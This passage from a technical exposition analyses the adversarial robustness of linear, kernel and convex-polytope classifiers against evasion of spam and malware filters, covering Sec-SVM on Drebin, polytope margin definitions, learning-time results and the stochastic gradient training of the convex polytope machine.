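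These guarantees cover only the training points, but an attacker starts from a new input. Xu and colleagues partly close this gap by treating each test input as a perturbed copy of a training point with the same label. They prove that, as the training set grows, almost all test inputs can be paired with a training point within any fixed distance. The proof divides the input space into small cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features, so the result gives little assurance for a filter with thousands of features. The proof also assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, but an attacker's inputs may not.

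### Spreading the weights over many features

The best-documented security test of these ideas used Drebin, an Android malware detector. Drebin records which permissions, system calls, network addresses and other strings an app contains, and passes these features to a linear SVM. Because the features are binary, the L1 distance between an app and its modified version is the number of features changed.

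An attacker who changes K features can lower the score by at most the sum of the K largest absolute weights. If the absolute weights add up to 1 and one feature has all the weight, a single change can lower the score by 1. With the weight spread equally over 10,000 features, a single change lowers it by only 0.0001. Spreading the weight evenly therefore forces the attacker to make many changes, each of which may break the malware or leave traces of tampering.

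In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) forced the weights of a soft-margin SVM to be more even by setting a lower and an upper bound on each weight, and called the result Sec-SVM. The bounds act much like an additional penalty on the largest absolute weight, which is the penalty for L1 changes in the theorem of Xu and colleagues.

Their data contained 121,329 benign apps and 5,615 malicious ones. In each of ten runs, they trained on 30,000 apps, used another 30,000 to simulate attackers who had to build their own copy of the detector, and tested on the rest. They kept the 10,000 most informative of more than a million features, and chose the bounds by weighing accuracy against resistance to simulated attacks. The strongest attacker knew all the weights and changed features in order of absolute weight. She could add any feature, but could remove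 only those found in the app's code, since deleting a permission or another declared component would stop the app from working.

Demontis and colleagues set every detector to raise false alarms on 1% of benign apps. Without attacks, an ensemble that averaged 50 SVMs detected over 96% of the malware, and the plain SVM and Sec-SVM detected slightly less. The strongest attacker cut the plain SVM's detection rate to 60% by changing two features, but had to change fifteen to cut Sec-SVM's rate as far. They describe this as a roughly tenfold improvement, though fifteen is 7.5 times two.

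They attribute the difference to the largest absolute weight, which averaged 0.5 for Sec-SVM, about 1 for the ensemble and 2.5 for the plain SVM. Rescaling a classifier changes its weights without moving its decision boundary, so the detection rates are better evidence.

Fifteen changes out of 10,000 features is still small. With enough changes, an attacker can give her malware almost the same feature vector as a benign app, and then no learning algorithm can tell them apart. Demontis and colleagues regard this as a weakness of the features themselves.

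Later tests suggest that the gain has limited practical value. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) describes an attack that produces working apps and had to change more features against Sec-SVM than against the plain SVM. But every app it successfully generated evaded the detector, and the changes to the apps themselves were about as large for both classifiers. *DeepTrust* (2025) reports that the field still lacks principled evaluation under evasion attacks, so small differences between published figures deserve little weight.

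*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) explains that a linear detector adds up the weights of the features it finds, so an attacker can add benign features to cancel malicious ones that are still present. Bounding the weights raises the number of additions needed but does not prevent this kind of evasion. Preventing it requires a monotonic detector, meaning one whose malware score cannot be lowered by any addition.

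A linear classifier is monotone when it has no negative weights, which a bounded SVM can achieve with a lower bound of zero. Demontis and colleagues tried lower bounds of −1, −0.5 and −0.1, so an attacker could still gain by adding features. Under monotonicity, benign features can no longer count as evidence, and Herzog and colleagues cite an earlier monotone detector whose detection rate fell by about 13%. They report that their own nonlinear monotone detector avoids this loss, and that none of five families of attacks evaded it. All five only added features, and the guarantee does not cover an attacker who can also remove or disguise malicious features.

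### Secure kernel machines

A kernel SVM draws a curved boundary by mapping each input x to a vector Φ(x), usually with many more dimensions than x, and training a linear SVM on these vectors. The theorem of Xu and colleagues still applies, but the adversary moves Φ(x) instead of x, and the mapped data must be inseparable. With the popular Gaussian kernel, exp(−g‖x − x'‖₂²), the mapped data are always separable, so the norm penalty gives only an upper bound on the worst loss.

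A margin in the mapped space can still protect the input if small input changes cause only small changes in Φ(x). For the Gaussian kernel,

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖² = 2 − 2·exp(−g‖δ‖₂²) ≤ 2g‖δ‖₂²

so a distance r from the boundary in the mapped space guarantees an L2 input margin of at least r/√(2g). The guarantee is r for g = 0.5 but only r/10 for g = 50. A defender who raises g to fit the training data more closely may therefore weaken it, unless r grows by at least as much.

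Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, likewise found the choice of kernel crucial. For linear classifiers, they recommended matching the norm penalty to the expected attack and weighting the two kinds of error differently. Experiments on spam and PDF malware supported both measures. For kernel machines, adjusting these weights and some kernel parameters improved security further, because the boundaries then enclosed the legitimate data more tightly. A linear filter accepts everything on one side of a plane, including inputs that resemble no legitimate message. If the accepted region is closed, the attacker must bring her input close to the legitimate data.

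## Worst-case and total margin of a convex polytope

A convex polytope is a region bounded by flat faces. Like a Gaussian kernel machine, it can enclose one class of inputs, but its faces lie in the input space itself, so the distance formula for linear classifiers applies to each face. The formula has different implications for the whole classifier depending on whether an input lies inside or outside the polytope.

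### Two clusters and two faces

A single flat boundary may leave a narrow margin even when the data look easy to classify. Suppose one kind of spam lies at (1, −2.8), another at (−2.8, 1) and ordinary mail at (−1, −1), where each feature is measured relative to a typical value and so can be negative. The best single boundary is the line x1 + x2 = −1.9, with an L2 margin of only 0.07. The two kinds of spam have opposite patterns, so a line that keeps both on one side has to pass between the ordinary mail and the midpoint of the two spam points.

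Two boundaries give a much wider margin. The line x1 = 0 separates the first kind of spam from ordinary mail, and x2 = 0 separates the second. A filter that blocks a message when either feature is positive has a margin of 1, about fourteen times as wide.

Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues (2014) motivate their classifier with a picture like this in *Large-Margin Convex Polytope Machine*. They expect such clusters when several different processes generate the positive inputs. They concede that a single plane will probably separate the classes perfectly in very high dimensions, but note that its margin might be very small.

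Their classifier computes K linear scores and takes the largest:

f(x) = max over k of (w_k·x + b_k)

The classifier labels an input x positive if f(x) > 0. The other inputs form the polytope, which may be unbounded. In the example, w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (0, 1) and both constants are zero, so the polytope is the quarter of the plane where neither feature is positive. The assigned face of x is the face with the highest score at x. With K = 1, this is an ordinary linear classifier.

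The polytope always encloses the negative class. Swapping the labels would require the region outside the polytope to be convex, which is generally impossible with two or more faces. To treat the classes alike, Kantchelian and colleagues train two polytopes, one around each class, and compare their scores. Finding the smallest change that evades this combination requires a solver.

### Distance from inside and from outside

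Let every weight vector w_k have an L2 length of 1. Each linear score is then the signed distance to that face's plane.

For an input inside the polytope, no score is positive, and an attacker can move it outside by making any one score positive. The assigned face requires the shortest move, because its score is closest to zero. Moving the input by |f(x)| along that face's weight vector reaches the boundary, and no shorter move can raise any score to zero, so the minimum evasion distance is exactly |f(x)|. For example, the point (−3, −4) has scores of −3 and −4, so it lies 3 from the boundary.

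An attacker who starts outside must bring every positive score down to zero. Bringing the highest score to zero requires a move of at least f(x), so f(x) is a lower bound on the distance the attacker must move. The bound is exact when that move leaves no other score positive. From (3, −4), for example, lowering x1 by 3 is enough. From (3, 4), where f(x) = 4, lowering x2 by 4 leads to (3, 0), which is still outside. The nearest point of the polytope is its corner at (0, 0), at a distance of 5.

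| Distance | Leaving from (−3, −4) | Entering from (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 2 |
| L1 | 3 | 7 |
| L2 | 3 | 5 |
| L-infinity | 3 | 4 |

As the L0 row shows, changing one unbounded feature is enough to cross a single plane but may not be enough to enter a polytope.

For norms other than L2, each face's score must be divided by the dual norm of its weights before faces are compared, and the nearest face may then differ from the assigned one. Suppose two faces have weights (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The point (−1, −0.75) has scores of −1 and −1.2, so the first face is nearer in L2. In L-infinity, the distances are 1 and 1.2/1.4 = 0.86, so the attacker leaves through the second face.

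The score of an outside point can underestimate its distance from the polytope by any factor. If a point scores 1 on each of 100 mutually perpendicular faces, f(x) is 1 but the L2 distance is 10. Two faces can produce the same gap if they meet in a sharp spike. With weight vectors of about (0.995, 0.1) and (−0.995, 0.1), the point (0, 10) scores 1 but lies 10 from the polytope. A sharper spike widens the gap.

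The score also depends on how the defender describes the polytope. Adding a third face, with weights (0.6, 0.8) and no constant, to the polytope with faces (1, 0) and (0, 1) changes no labels, because the new face touches the polytope only at its corner. But it raises the score of (3, 4) from 4 to 5, the true distance. A defender can compute the exact distance for any point by finding the nearest point that satisfies K linear inequalities. This is a convex problem that standard solvers handle well, unlike the NP-complete search for evasions of tree ensembles.

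Kantchelian and colleagues normalise slightly differently. They append a constant 1 to every input and treat b_k as one more weight, so w_k and b_k together have unit length. If b_k is non-zero, w_k is then shorter than 1, and the score underestimates the distance inside the polytope as well. For example, with one feature, w = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the input −3 scores −1 but lies 1.67 from the boundary. Gottlieb, Kaufman and colleagues (2018), in *Learning convex polytopes with margin*, warn that this normalisation can shrink a margin by an arbitrarily large factor. If the defender first scales the data to lie within distance 1 of the origin, and every face passes through that region, the margin shrinks by at most a factor of √2.

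### Which class to enclose

If a filter's polytope encloses ordinary mail, a spammer starts outside and must get to the inner side of every face, so she has to move at least f(x) and possibly much farther. If the polytope encloses spam instead, she starts inside and only has to cross the nearest face, so her distance from the other faces gives the filter no protection.

Extra faces therefore have opposite effects in the two designs. A new face can only shrink the polytope, so it never brings an outside message closer to the boundary or takes an inside message further from it. Adding a face to a polytope around ordinary mail can make evasion harder for the spam outside, but never easier, at the risk of cutting off legitimate messages. Adding one to a polytope around spam can make evasion easier for the spam still inside, but never harder. An attacker who has worked out a single face can cross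 it to leave a polytope around spam, but knowing one face may not be enough to enter a polytope around ordinary mail.

Enclosing the benign class has two weaknesses. A polytope that contains two benign messages also contains every point on the line between them, so if benign mail forms separate clusters, the filter also accepts messages in the gaps. And if a feature has a negative weight in every face, an attacker can lower all the scores by adding more of it. Allowing no negative weights in any face removes the second weakness and makes the whole filter monotonic, like the detector of Herzog and colleagues.

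### Worst-case margin and total margin

Kantchelian and colleagues define two margins for a polytope that separates the training data. Let y_i be the label of training point x_i, and let every face have unit length.

worst-case margin = min over all points i of y_i·f(x_i)

total margin = Σ over faces k of (min over the points i assigned to face k of y_i·f(x_i))

According to the author response published with the NIPS reviews of *Large-Margin Convex Polytope Machine*, the worst-case margin is the traditional notion and the total margin is new. Because the score never exceeds the distance, the worst-case margin is a lower bound on the evasion cost of every training point.

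They object that maximising the worst-case margin leaves the other K − 1 faces "wiggling". Once the face with the smallest margin is in its best position, the others can move freely as long as none of their margins becomes smaller than that one. For example, suppose ordinary mail is at N = (−1, −4), spam is at A = (1, −4) and B = (−1, 4), and the polytope has one vertical and one horizontal face. The distances in the table are exact.

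| Position of the faces | Distance of N | Distance of A | Distance of B | Worst-case margin | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 and x2 = 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| x1 = 0 and x2 = 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| x1 = −0.9 and x2 = −3.8 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 7.8 | 0.1 | 7.9 |

N and A are 2 apart, so no classifier can have a worst-case margin above 1. The first two polytopes both have a worst-case margin of 1, and moving the horizontal face anywhere between x2 = −3 and x2 = 3 keeps it at 1. The spammer at B has to move 7 when the face is at one end of that range and only 1 when it is at the other, but the worst-case margin is the same.

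The total margin is larger for the second polytope than for the first, as it should be. But it is largest for the third, although N is only 0.1 from the boundary, because the wide margin of the horizontal face offsets the narrow margin of the vertical one. With ordinary mail inside, the filter would block legitimate messages that differ slightly from N. With spam inside instead, a spammer at N could evade the filter with a change of just over 0.1. A total margin of T guarantees only that some face has a margin of at least T/K.

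The definition allows this because an enclosed point counts only towards its assigned face. The horizontal face can move almost as close to N as the vertical one is, and its term of the sum still won't include N's distance. Adding a third dimension, with a second spam cluster like B and a matching face, strengthens the effect. The largest total margin such faces can give then rises from about 15 to about 16 as N's distance falls from 1 to 0.

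The objective that Kantchelian and colleagues use in training avoids this problem because it requires a separate margin between each face and all the enclosed points. On these three points, it selects the second polytope. One of the NIPS reviewers complained that the connection between this objective and the total margin was unclear. The example supports that complaint, although here the difference between the two helps the defender.

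Their bound on the error rate also penalises narrow faces. With probability at least 1 − δ over m random training points, it holds that

error rate ≤ average hinge loss + A·Σ B_k/√m + √(ln(2/δ)/(2m))

where A is a constant and B_k is an upper limit, fixed in advance, on the length of face k's weights. The weights no longer have unit length here, and a narrow face needs long weights to bring the hinge loss to zero. The second polytope achieves that with lengths of 1 and 0.25, a sum of 1.25, whereas the vertical face of the third needs a length of at least 10 by itself. Kantchelian and colleagues call the bound very loose, since it grows with the number of faces and they saw no overfitting when they added more. They conjecture that a bound independent of K exists.

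### Other definitions of polytope margin

Gottlieb and colleagues distinguish a point's distance from the polytope's boundary, which is its evasion cost, from its score when the polytope's faces have unit normal vectors. Their γ-envelope contains every point within distance γ of the boundary. Their γ-margin contains every point whose score lies between −γ and γ, and they identify it with the worst-case margin of the convex polytope machine. The two regions coincide inside the polytope. Outside it, the γ-margin contains the γ-envelope and can extend arbitrarily far beyond it, as the spike shows.

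They also prove that the gap is limited when all possible inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin and at least one lies inside the polytope at a depth of at least γ. Any input more than γ from the polytope then has a score above γ²/2. The straight line from an outside input with score s to the deep input has length at most 2. Along this line, each face's score changes at a constant rate, from at most s to at most −γ, so every face's score is zero or less at a fraction s/(s + γ) of the way. The outside input is therefore within 2s/(s + γ) of the polytope, which is less than γ when s is γ²/2 or less.

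If all the spam is more than 0.1 from a polytope around ordinary mail, the spam's scores are therefore guaranteed only to exceed 0.005. A learning algorithm that looks for large scores can still find a polytope in such data, but it may have to look for a margin much smaller than the actual margin.

*Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Klivans and Servedio, 2006) defines the margin as the smallest input margin divided by the length of the longest data point, which makes it independent of units. Its construction, however, has the stronger requirement that every data point be at least that far from every face's plane. With faces (1, 0) and (0, 1), the point (3, 0) violates this requirement because it lies on the second face's plane, although it is a distance of 3 from the polytope.

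Other definitions require a margin on only one side of the boundary. In *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), points outside the polytope must lie at least γ beyond some face, while points inside may touch the boundary. *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (Patel and Vempala, 2026) uses the same kind of condition, scaled by the size of the data. Such a condition guarantees a margin against a spammer who has to enter a polytope around ordinary mail, but not when the polytope surrounds the spam instead.

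### Learning a polytope from data with a margin

Theoretical work on these margins is mostly about how quickly a program can learn a polytope from examples. The program receives labelled inputs drawn at random from an unknown distribution. With high probability, it must return a classifier with an error rate of at most ε on new inputs from the same distribution.

A separating polytope is easy to find with one face but hard to find with two. Gottlieb and colleagues cite a 1988 proof by Megiddo that it is NP-complete to decide whether an intersection of two half-spaces can separate two sets of points. *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman, Patel and Servedio, 2026) presents the first algorithm that learns even two faces in less than exponential time without assuming a margin. For d features and K faces, it takes time 2^(√d·(log d)^O(K)).

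A margin helps because a slightly tilted face still classifies the data correctly. Arriaga and Vempala's *An Algorithmic Theory of Learning* (2006) summarises the principle as "more robust concepts are easier to learn". Their method projects the data onto random directions, which roughly preserves distances, and searches for the faces in the lower-dimensional space. Later algorithms improved the running time. In the table, γ is the margin under each paper's own definition and m is the number of training points.

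| Work | Main term of the running time | What the algorithm returns |
|---|---|---|
| Arriaga and Vempala | (K log K)^O((K/γ²)·log(K/γ)) | a polytope |
| Klivans and Servedio | d·(K/γ)^O(K·log K·log(1/γ)) | the sign of a polynomial |
| Gottlieb and colleagues | m^O((1/γ²)·log(1/γ)) | a polytope with about K·log m faces |
| Patel and Vempala | 2^O(√(d·log(1/γ)·log K)) | a combination of half-spaces |

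Klivans and Servedio replace the search for faces with a perceptron that learns a polynomial. For a fixed number of faces, its running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial in 1/γ. Their ultimate goal is an algorithm that learns two faces in time polynomial in d and 1/γ, as the perceptron does for one. Research on the two-face case was still continuing in 2025, when *Learning Intersections of Two Margin Halfspaces under Factorizable Distributions* addressed it for a restricted family of distributions.

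Gottlieb and colleagues build the polytope greedily. From a large list of candidate faces, their algorithm picks the one that cuts off the most outside points while keeping all enclosed points inside, removes the points it has cut off, and repeats. One of the K true faces always cuts off at least 1/K of the remaining outside points, so about K·log m rounds are enough. The resulting polytope can have more than K faces, but the algorithm runs faster than a search for exactly K. Gottlieb and colleagues prove that approximating the smallest number of faces is NP-hard, even with a margin, and that finding exactly K faces takes time exponential in K/γ² under a standard assumption. In simulations with up to 20 dimensions, a simplified version of the algorithm needed at most about three times as many faces as the polytope that generated the labels.

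Patel and Vempala's algorithm avoids an exponential dependence on either K or 1/γ. It draws many enclosed points and only a few outside points, then picks a random plane from all that separate the two samples. If one true face cuts off every outside point in the sample, the margin ensures that planes close to this face also separate the samples, so these planes make up a reasonable share of the choices. Planes that cut off very few of all outside points seldom separate the samples. The algorithm repeats this many times and combines the useful planes.

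For polytopes with many faces and small margins, the algorithm's running time matches known lower bounds up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. One of these bounds applies to every algorithm that uses the data only through estimated averages, and others depend on cryptographic assumptions. A second version of the algorithm tolerates outside points with small scores. It returns a polytope whose error rate is at most ε plus the share of such points.

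In most of these results, however, the margin is an assumption about the data, and the guarantee concerns ordinary accuracy. The learned boundary may run close to the inputs even if the true one does not. For example, *Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2024) proves that the learned classifier's ordinary error is at most ε more than the error the best polytope would have if an attacker could move every input by γ. This doesn't limit how often an attacker could fool the learned classifier.

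Gottlieb and colleagues guarantee that their polytope has a worst-case margin of at least γ/4 on the training points, and they count a new input as an error if it falls inside that margin, even on the correct side. With enough training data, all but a share ε of new inputs from the same distribution therefore get the right label and have an evasion cost of at least γ/4. This requires on the order of K/(εγ²) examples, times logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of features. For K = 10, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, K/(εγ²) is 100,000.

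Finding a large-margin polytope can take too long to be practical. At γ = 0.1, the running time involves m raised to a power of about 100 or more. Patel and Vempala's algorithm is also impractical for a detector with 10,000 features, such as the reduced version of Drebin, because √d is 100 and 2^100 steps are infeasible. Kantchelian and colleagues instead train their polytope with a fast heuristic, which Gottlieb and colleagues note has no rigorous guarantee on its running time.

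## How the convex polytope machine is trained

Training a convex polytope machine (CPM) means choosing its K faces together. Kantchelian and colleagues turn the total margin, in a few steps, into an objective that a simple algorithm can minimise. This matters for evasion because the final objective protects the worst-case margin better than the total margin does.

Let W_k be the weights w_k of face k with its constant b_k appended. If every input x also has a 1 appended, the score of face k is W_k·x.

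### From the total margin to a sum of squares

The starting problem is to find rows W_k of length 1 with the largest total margin. With m_k for the margin of face k, it reads

maximise Σ m_k subject to y_i(W_k·x_i) ≥ m_k for every point i and its assigned face k

Kantchelian and colleagues then divide each row by its own margin. The new row has length 1/m_k and gives its assigned points a score margin of at least 1, so the problem becomes

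maximise Σ 1/‖W_k‖ subject to y_i(W_k·x_i) ≥ 1 for every point i and its assigned face k

With one face, this is the rescaling that led to the hard-margin SVM. Kantchelian and colleagues call the two problems equivalent for any K, but dividing the rows by different amounts can change which face has the highest score. In the earlier example with three messages, the polytope with the largest total margin had faces at x1 = −0.9 and x2 = −3.8, with margins of 0.1 and 7.8. The ordinary message N scored −0.1 on the vertical face and −0.2 on the horizontal one. Dividing each score by its face's margin gives −1 and −0.026, so N is now assigned to the horizontal face, where its score margin is far below 1. The rescaled problem therefore excludes this polytope.

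The next step treats the two classes differently. If the highest of a negative point's K scores is at most −1, all the others are too, so the constraint can apply to every face. A positive point needs a score of at least 1 only on its assigned face. Finally, Kantchelian and colleagues replace the sum of inverse lengths with a smoother objective, the sum of squared lengths:

minimise Σ ‖W_k‖² subject to

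- W_k·x_i ≤ −1 for every negative point i and every face k
- max over k of W_k·x_i ≥ 1 for every positive point i

If the polytope encloses legitimate mail, every legitimate message must lie on the inner side of every face, but a spam message is blocked if it lies on the outer side of just one.

The constraint on positive points makes the problem non-convex. In a convex problem, the average of two permitted solutions is also permitted, and an algorithm that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck at a poor solution. Suppose there are two faces and a positive input with a single feature equal to 1, and ignore the constants. If the faces have weights 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, the input's highest score is 1. Averaging these two solutions gives both faces a weight of 0.5, so the highest score falls to 0.5, which breaks the constraint.

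The difficulty would disappear if each positive point were assigned in advance to a face that must accept it. Every constraint would then involve a single face, so the problem would split into K separate SVMs, each trained on all the negative points and its own share of the positive ones. But two faces and only 100 positive points already give 2^100 possible assignments. Allowing extra faces does not remove the difficulty in general. Patel and Vempala cite a proof that, when K can grow with the problem, finding a polytope remains hard even if the learner may use almost d times as many faces as necessary, where d is the number of features.

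Real data are noisy, so the practical version permits violations and penalises them with the hinge loss:

minimise λ Σ ‖W_k‖² + Σ over negatives Σ over k of max(0, 1 + W_k·x_i) + Σ over positives of max(0, 1 − max over k of W_k·x_i)

The constant λ sets the weight of the norm penalty. Kantchelian and colleagues also write the problem with one slack variable per point, which penalises a negative point only for its worst face, whereas the summed version penalises it for every constraint it violates. For example, a negative point that scores 0.5 on each of ten faces adds 1.5 to the slack version and 15 to the summed one. Their algorithm follows the summed version, because only that version splits exactly into separate SVMs once the assignments are fixed.

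Summing over the faces gives the enclosed class more influence as K grows. *cpm*, a C++ implementation by the GitHub user alkant, lets users adjust the relative weight of negative and positive points, which can offset this effect.

### What the new objective protects

The sum of squared row lengths and the total margin rank polytopes differently. The table compares two pairs of row lengths, where each face's margin is the inverse of its row's length.

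| Lengths of the two rows | Total margin | Sum of squares | Smaller of the two margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.2 and 3 | 5.33 | 9.04 | 0.33 |

Maximising the total margin favours rows of lengths 0.2 and 3 over rows of equal length, because one very wide margin outweighs a narrow one, whereas minimising the sum of squares favours equal lengths, since a single long row adds a lot to the sum.

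The NIPS reviewer who found the connection to the total margin unclear also doubted the value of a relaxation that was still non-convex. Kantchelian and colleagues replied that they wanted to confine the non-convexity to the assignment of positive points, not to make the problem convex. That assignment resembles clustering, so they could use clustering-like heuristics for it and SVM methods for the rest. They considered the change of objective sound for K = 1, and for larger K they relied on their experiments and their error bound. Their reply explains the design but leaves the link to the total margin unclear.

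An inequality supplies part of the link. If S is the sum of squares, then

Σ 1/‖W_k‖ ≥ K·√K / √S

so reducing S raises a lower bound on the sum of inverse lengths. The two sides are equal when all the rows have the same length. For lengths of 0.2 and 3, the bound is only 0.94, although the sum of inverse lengths is 5.33.

The objective has a firmer connection to the worst-case margin. If a polytope satisfies all the constraints without slack, every training point has an L2 input margin of at least 1/√S. This follows because no row is longer than √S. A positive point scores at least 1 on its assigned face, so it lies at least 1/√S outside that face's plane and at least as far from the polytope. A negative point scores −1 or less on every face, so it lies at least 1/√S from every plane. For the two pairs in the table, the guaranteed margins are 0.71 and 0.33.

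Maximising the worst-case margin itself would mean minimising the length of the longest row. Here the rescaling is exact, because it divides every row by the same number. If the polytope with the best worst-case margin has a longest row of length M, the squared lengths of its K rows sum to at most K·M². The polytope with the smallest sum of squares therefore has no row longer than √K·M, so its worst-case margin is at least 1/√K of the best possible, or 32% for ten faces and 10% for a hundred.

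Although using the sum of squares may cause this loss, it also keeps the other faces from "wiggling". In the three-message example, leaving out the constants, the longest weight vector has length 1 whether the horizontal face is at x2 = 3 or x2 = 0, but the sum of squares is 2 at x2 = 3 and 1.06 at x2 = 0. Minimising the sum therefore moves the face to x2 = 0, further from the spammer at B.

### The effect of the constant term

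Because each row includes its constant b_k, the guarantee of 1/√S is valid but may be far too low. If a negative point lies at 9 and a positive one at 11, the best boundary is at 10, with w = 1 and b = −10. Both points are 1 from the boundary, but 1/√S is only about 0.1.

Penalising the constant can also move the boundary. With a negative point at −5 and a positive point at 1, an ordinary SVM puts the boundary midway, at −2, and both points have a margin of 3. Its weight is w = 1/3 and its constant is b = 2/3, so the sum of their squares is 0.56. The values w = 0.5 and b = 0.5 satisfy the same constraints with a sum of 0.5, so they give a lower value of the CPM's objective. They put the boundary at −1, which reduces the worst-case margin to 2.

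Because the penalty includes b_k, the result of training depends on where each feature's zero lies, even though shifting all the data equally doesn't change the distances between points. A defender can reduce this effect by centring the features or by appending a constant larger than 1 to each feature vector, so that a smaller extra weight produces the same b_k. Removing b_k from the penalty eliminates the effect.

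### Earlier polytope learners

Several researchers had trained polytope classifiers before 2014, and Kantchelian and colleagues compare their own method with these earlier ones. Fischer (1995) looked for the polygon with the fewest misclassified points, but his algorithm takes more than n¹² steps for n points. He also minimised the margin to simplify his proofs. Takács (2010) trained with a smooth approximation of the maximum and predicted with the exact maximum, a mismatch that may reduce accuracy. On a chess data set, his method took eight times as long to train as a kernel SVM.

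The closest predecessor is Manwani and Sastry's *Polyceptron* (2011), a perceptron for polytopes. Its online version updates the weights like an ordinary perceptron, and its batch version alternates between assigning points to faces and updating the faces. *Polyceptron* reports better results than decision trees and specialised polytope methods, but according to Kantchelian and colleagues, the data sets had at most 1,000 points. More importantly for evasion, *Polyceptron*'s objective has no norm penalty. The online version stops changing once every training point is on the correct side, however close the boundary is to the data.

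Wang and co-authors (2011) designed the adaptive multi-hyperplane machine (AMM) for large data sets. Like the CPM, it combines several linear scores and is trained by stochastic gradient descent, but it adjusts the number of hyperplanes during training and prunes weights. It penalises the same sum of squares as the CPM. Kantchelian and colleagues say this penalty suggests behaviour like that of the total margin, although the AMM's multi-class design has no direct interpretation in terms of margins.

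### Stochastic gradient training

Kantchelian and colleagues wanted an algorithm that could handle several million examples with a large number of features, most of them zero. They chose stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each training example. All rows start at zero. At step t, with step size η = 1/(λt), the algorithm does the following.

1. It picks a training example x.
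2. If x is negative, it subtracts ηx from every row whose score is above −1.
3. If x is positive and its highest score is below 1, it adds ηx to one row, normally the one with the highest score.
4. It multiplies all rows by 1 − ηλ, which is 1 − 1/t.

The last step implements the norm penalty. Because its factor is zero at t = 1, the first example leaves no trace.

This example uses two faces, two features and λ = 0.5. After step 3, the rows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), where the third entry is for the constant. At step 4, the step size is 0.5 and the algorithm picks a positive example at (0.6, 0.2), or (0.6, 0.2, 1) with the constant appended. Its scores are 0.6 and 0.2. The higher score is below 1, so the algorithm adds half the example to the first row, which becomes (1.3, 0.1, 0.5). It then multiplies both rows by 0.75. The example now scores 0.975 on the first face, almost the required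 1.

At step 5, the step size is 0.4 and the algorithm picks a negative example at (−0.5, −0.5). The example scores −0.15 on the first face and −0.375 on the second. Both scores are negative, so the classifier already labels the example correctly, but both are above −1. The algorithm therefore subtracts 0.4 times the example from both rows and multiplies them by 0.8.

| | First row | Second row | Scores of the positive example | Scores of the negative example |
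|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step 3 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.6 and 0.2 | −0.5 and −0.5 |
| After step 4 | (0.975, 0.075, 0.375) | (0, 0.75, 0) | 0.975 and 0.15 | −0.15 and −0.375 |
| After step 5 | (0.94, 0.22, −0.02) | (0.16, 0.76, −0.32) | 0.59 and −0.07 | −0.60 and −0.78 |

The negative update undoes most of the gain from the positive one, and the algorithm needs many such steps to settle. Combining all T steps gives a simple formula for each final row:

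W_k = (1/(λT)) · Σ s_t·(1 − 1/t)·x_t

Here s_t is 1 if step t added its example to row k, −1 if it subtracted the example, and 0 otherwise. Apart from the first few steps, every change has almost the same weight, so each face is a scaled sum of the positive examples added to it minus the negative examples that came too close. When Kantchelian and colleagues compared runs of different lengths, they set λ = 1/(CT), which makes the factor in front of the sum a constant C.

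### Keeping every face in use

In practice, plain stochastic gradient descent assigned most positive examples to a few faces and left the others useless. This is partly because all K rows start at zero and a negative example changes them all in the same way, while the first positive example that causes an update changes only one row. If the features are never negative, as with pixel values or word counts, that row then scores higher than the others on every later positive example that shares a nonzero feature with the first, and all examples share the appended 1. The same row therefore tends to receive the next positive example as well.

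Once a large mixed cluster is assigned to one face, splitting it between two faces may temporarily reduce accuracy, so a training method that only moves downhill on the loss tends not to split it. The result is close to a single linear classifier, and its margin stays narrow even though the extra faces were meant to widen it.

Kantchelian and colleagues counter this with a rule based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the faces share the positive examples. If n_k of n examples belong to face k, the entropy is

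−Σ (n_k/n)·log₂(n_k/n)

The entropy of the assignment of positive examples to faces is zero when one face has all the examples and log₂ K when all K faces have equally many. The user sets a minimum entropy h. When a positive example needs an update, the algorithm updates the example's highest-scoring face if assigning the example to that face would leave the entropy at h or above. Otherwise, it updates the highest-scoring face among those whose selection would raise the current entropy.

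Suppose the algorithm has recorded nine positive examples, eight for the first face and one for the second, and that h is 0.8. The entropy is 0.50. The positive example from step 4 scores highest on the first face, but assigning it there would reduce the entropy to 0.47. Assigning it to the second face would raise the entropy to 0.72, so the algorithm updates the second row, which becomes (0.225, 0.825, 0.375) after shrinking. The example now scores higher on the second face (0.675) than on the first (0.45).

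The algorithm still records the first face for this example, because it records the faces that would have been chosen by score alone. It uses this record to measure how evenly the weights divide the examples, so redirected updates do not count until they have changed the scores. The record is only approximate, because the algorithm revises an example's entry only when that example needs another update.

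Setting h = 0 turns the rule off. In the code published by alkant, the user enters the exponential of the entropy, a number between 1 and K that can be read as the effective number of faces in use. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledged that they had no theoretical justification for the rule. It also has no direct connection with the margin. It forces positive examples onto different faces even if a single face would separate them from the negatives by a wider margin, so its usefulness depends on whether the data contain several clusters.

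### Two polytopes for two classes

In their experiments, Kantchelian and colleagues used the version with two polytopes, which treats the classes alike. One polytope has the score f₋ and encloses the negative class, and the other has the score f₊ and encloses the positive class. An input is positive if

f₋(x) − f₊(x) > 0

Each score is negative inside its own polytope and positive outside it. A positive training point that satisfies both sets of constraints has f₋ ≥ 1 and f₊ ≤ −1, so f₋ − f₊ is at least 2. For a negative training point that satisfies them, the difference is at most −2. Swapping the labels swaps the two polytopes and reverses the sign of the difference, so neither class has a special role.

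The combination also labels inputs that lie in both polytopes or in neither. Its boundary does not have to enclose a convex region, so it is more flexible than either polytope alone. The implementation from alkant trains one polytope at a time for a chosen outer class, so users have to train twice and subtract the scores.

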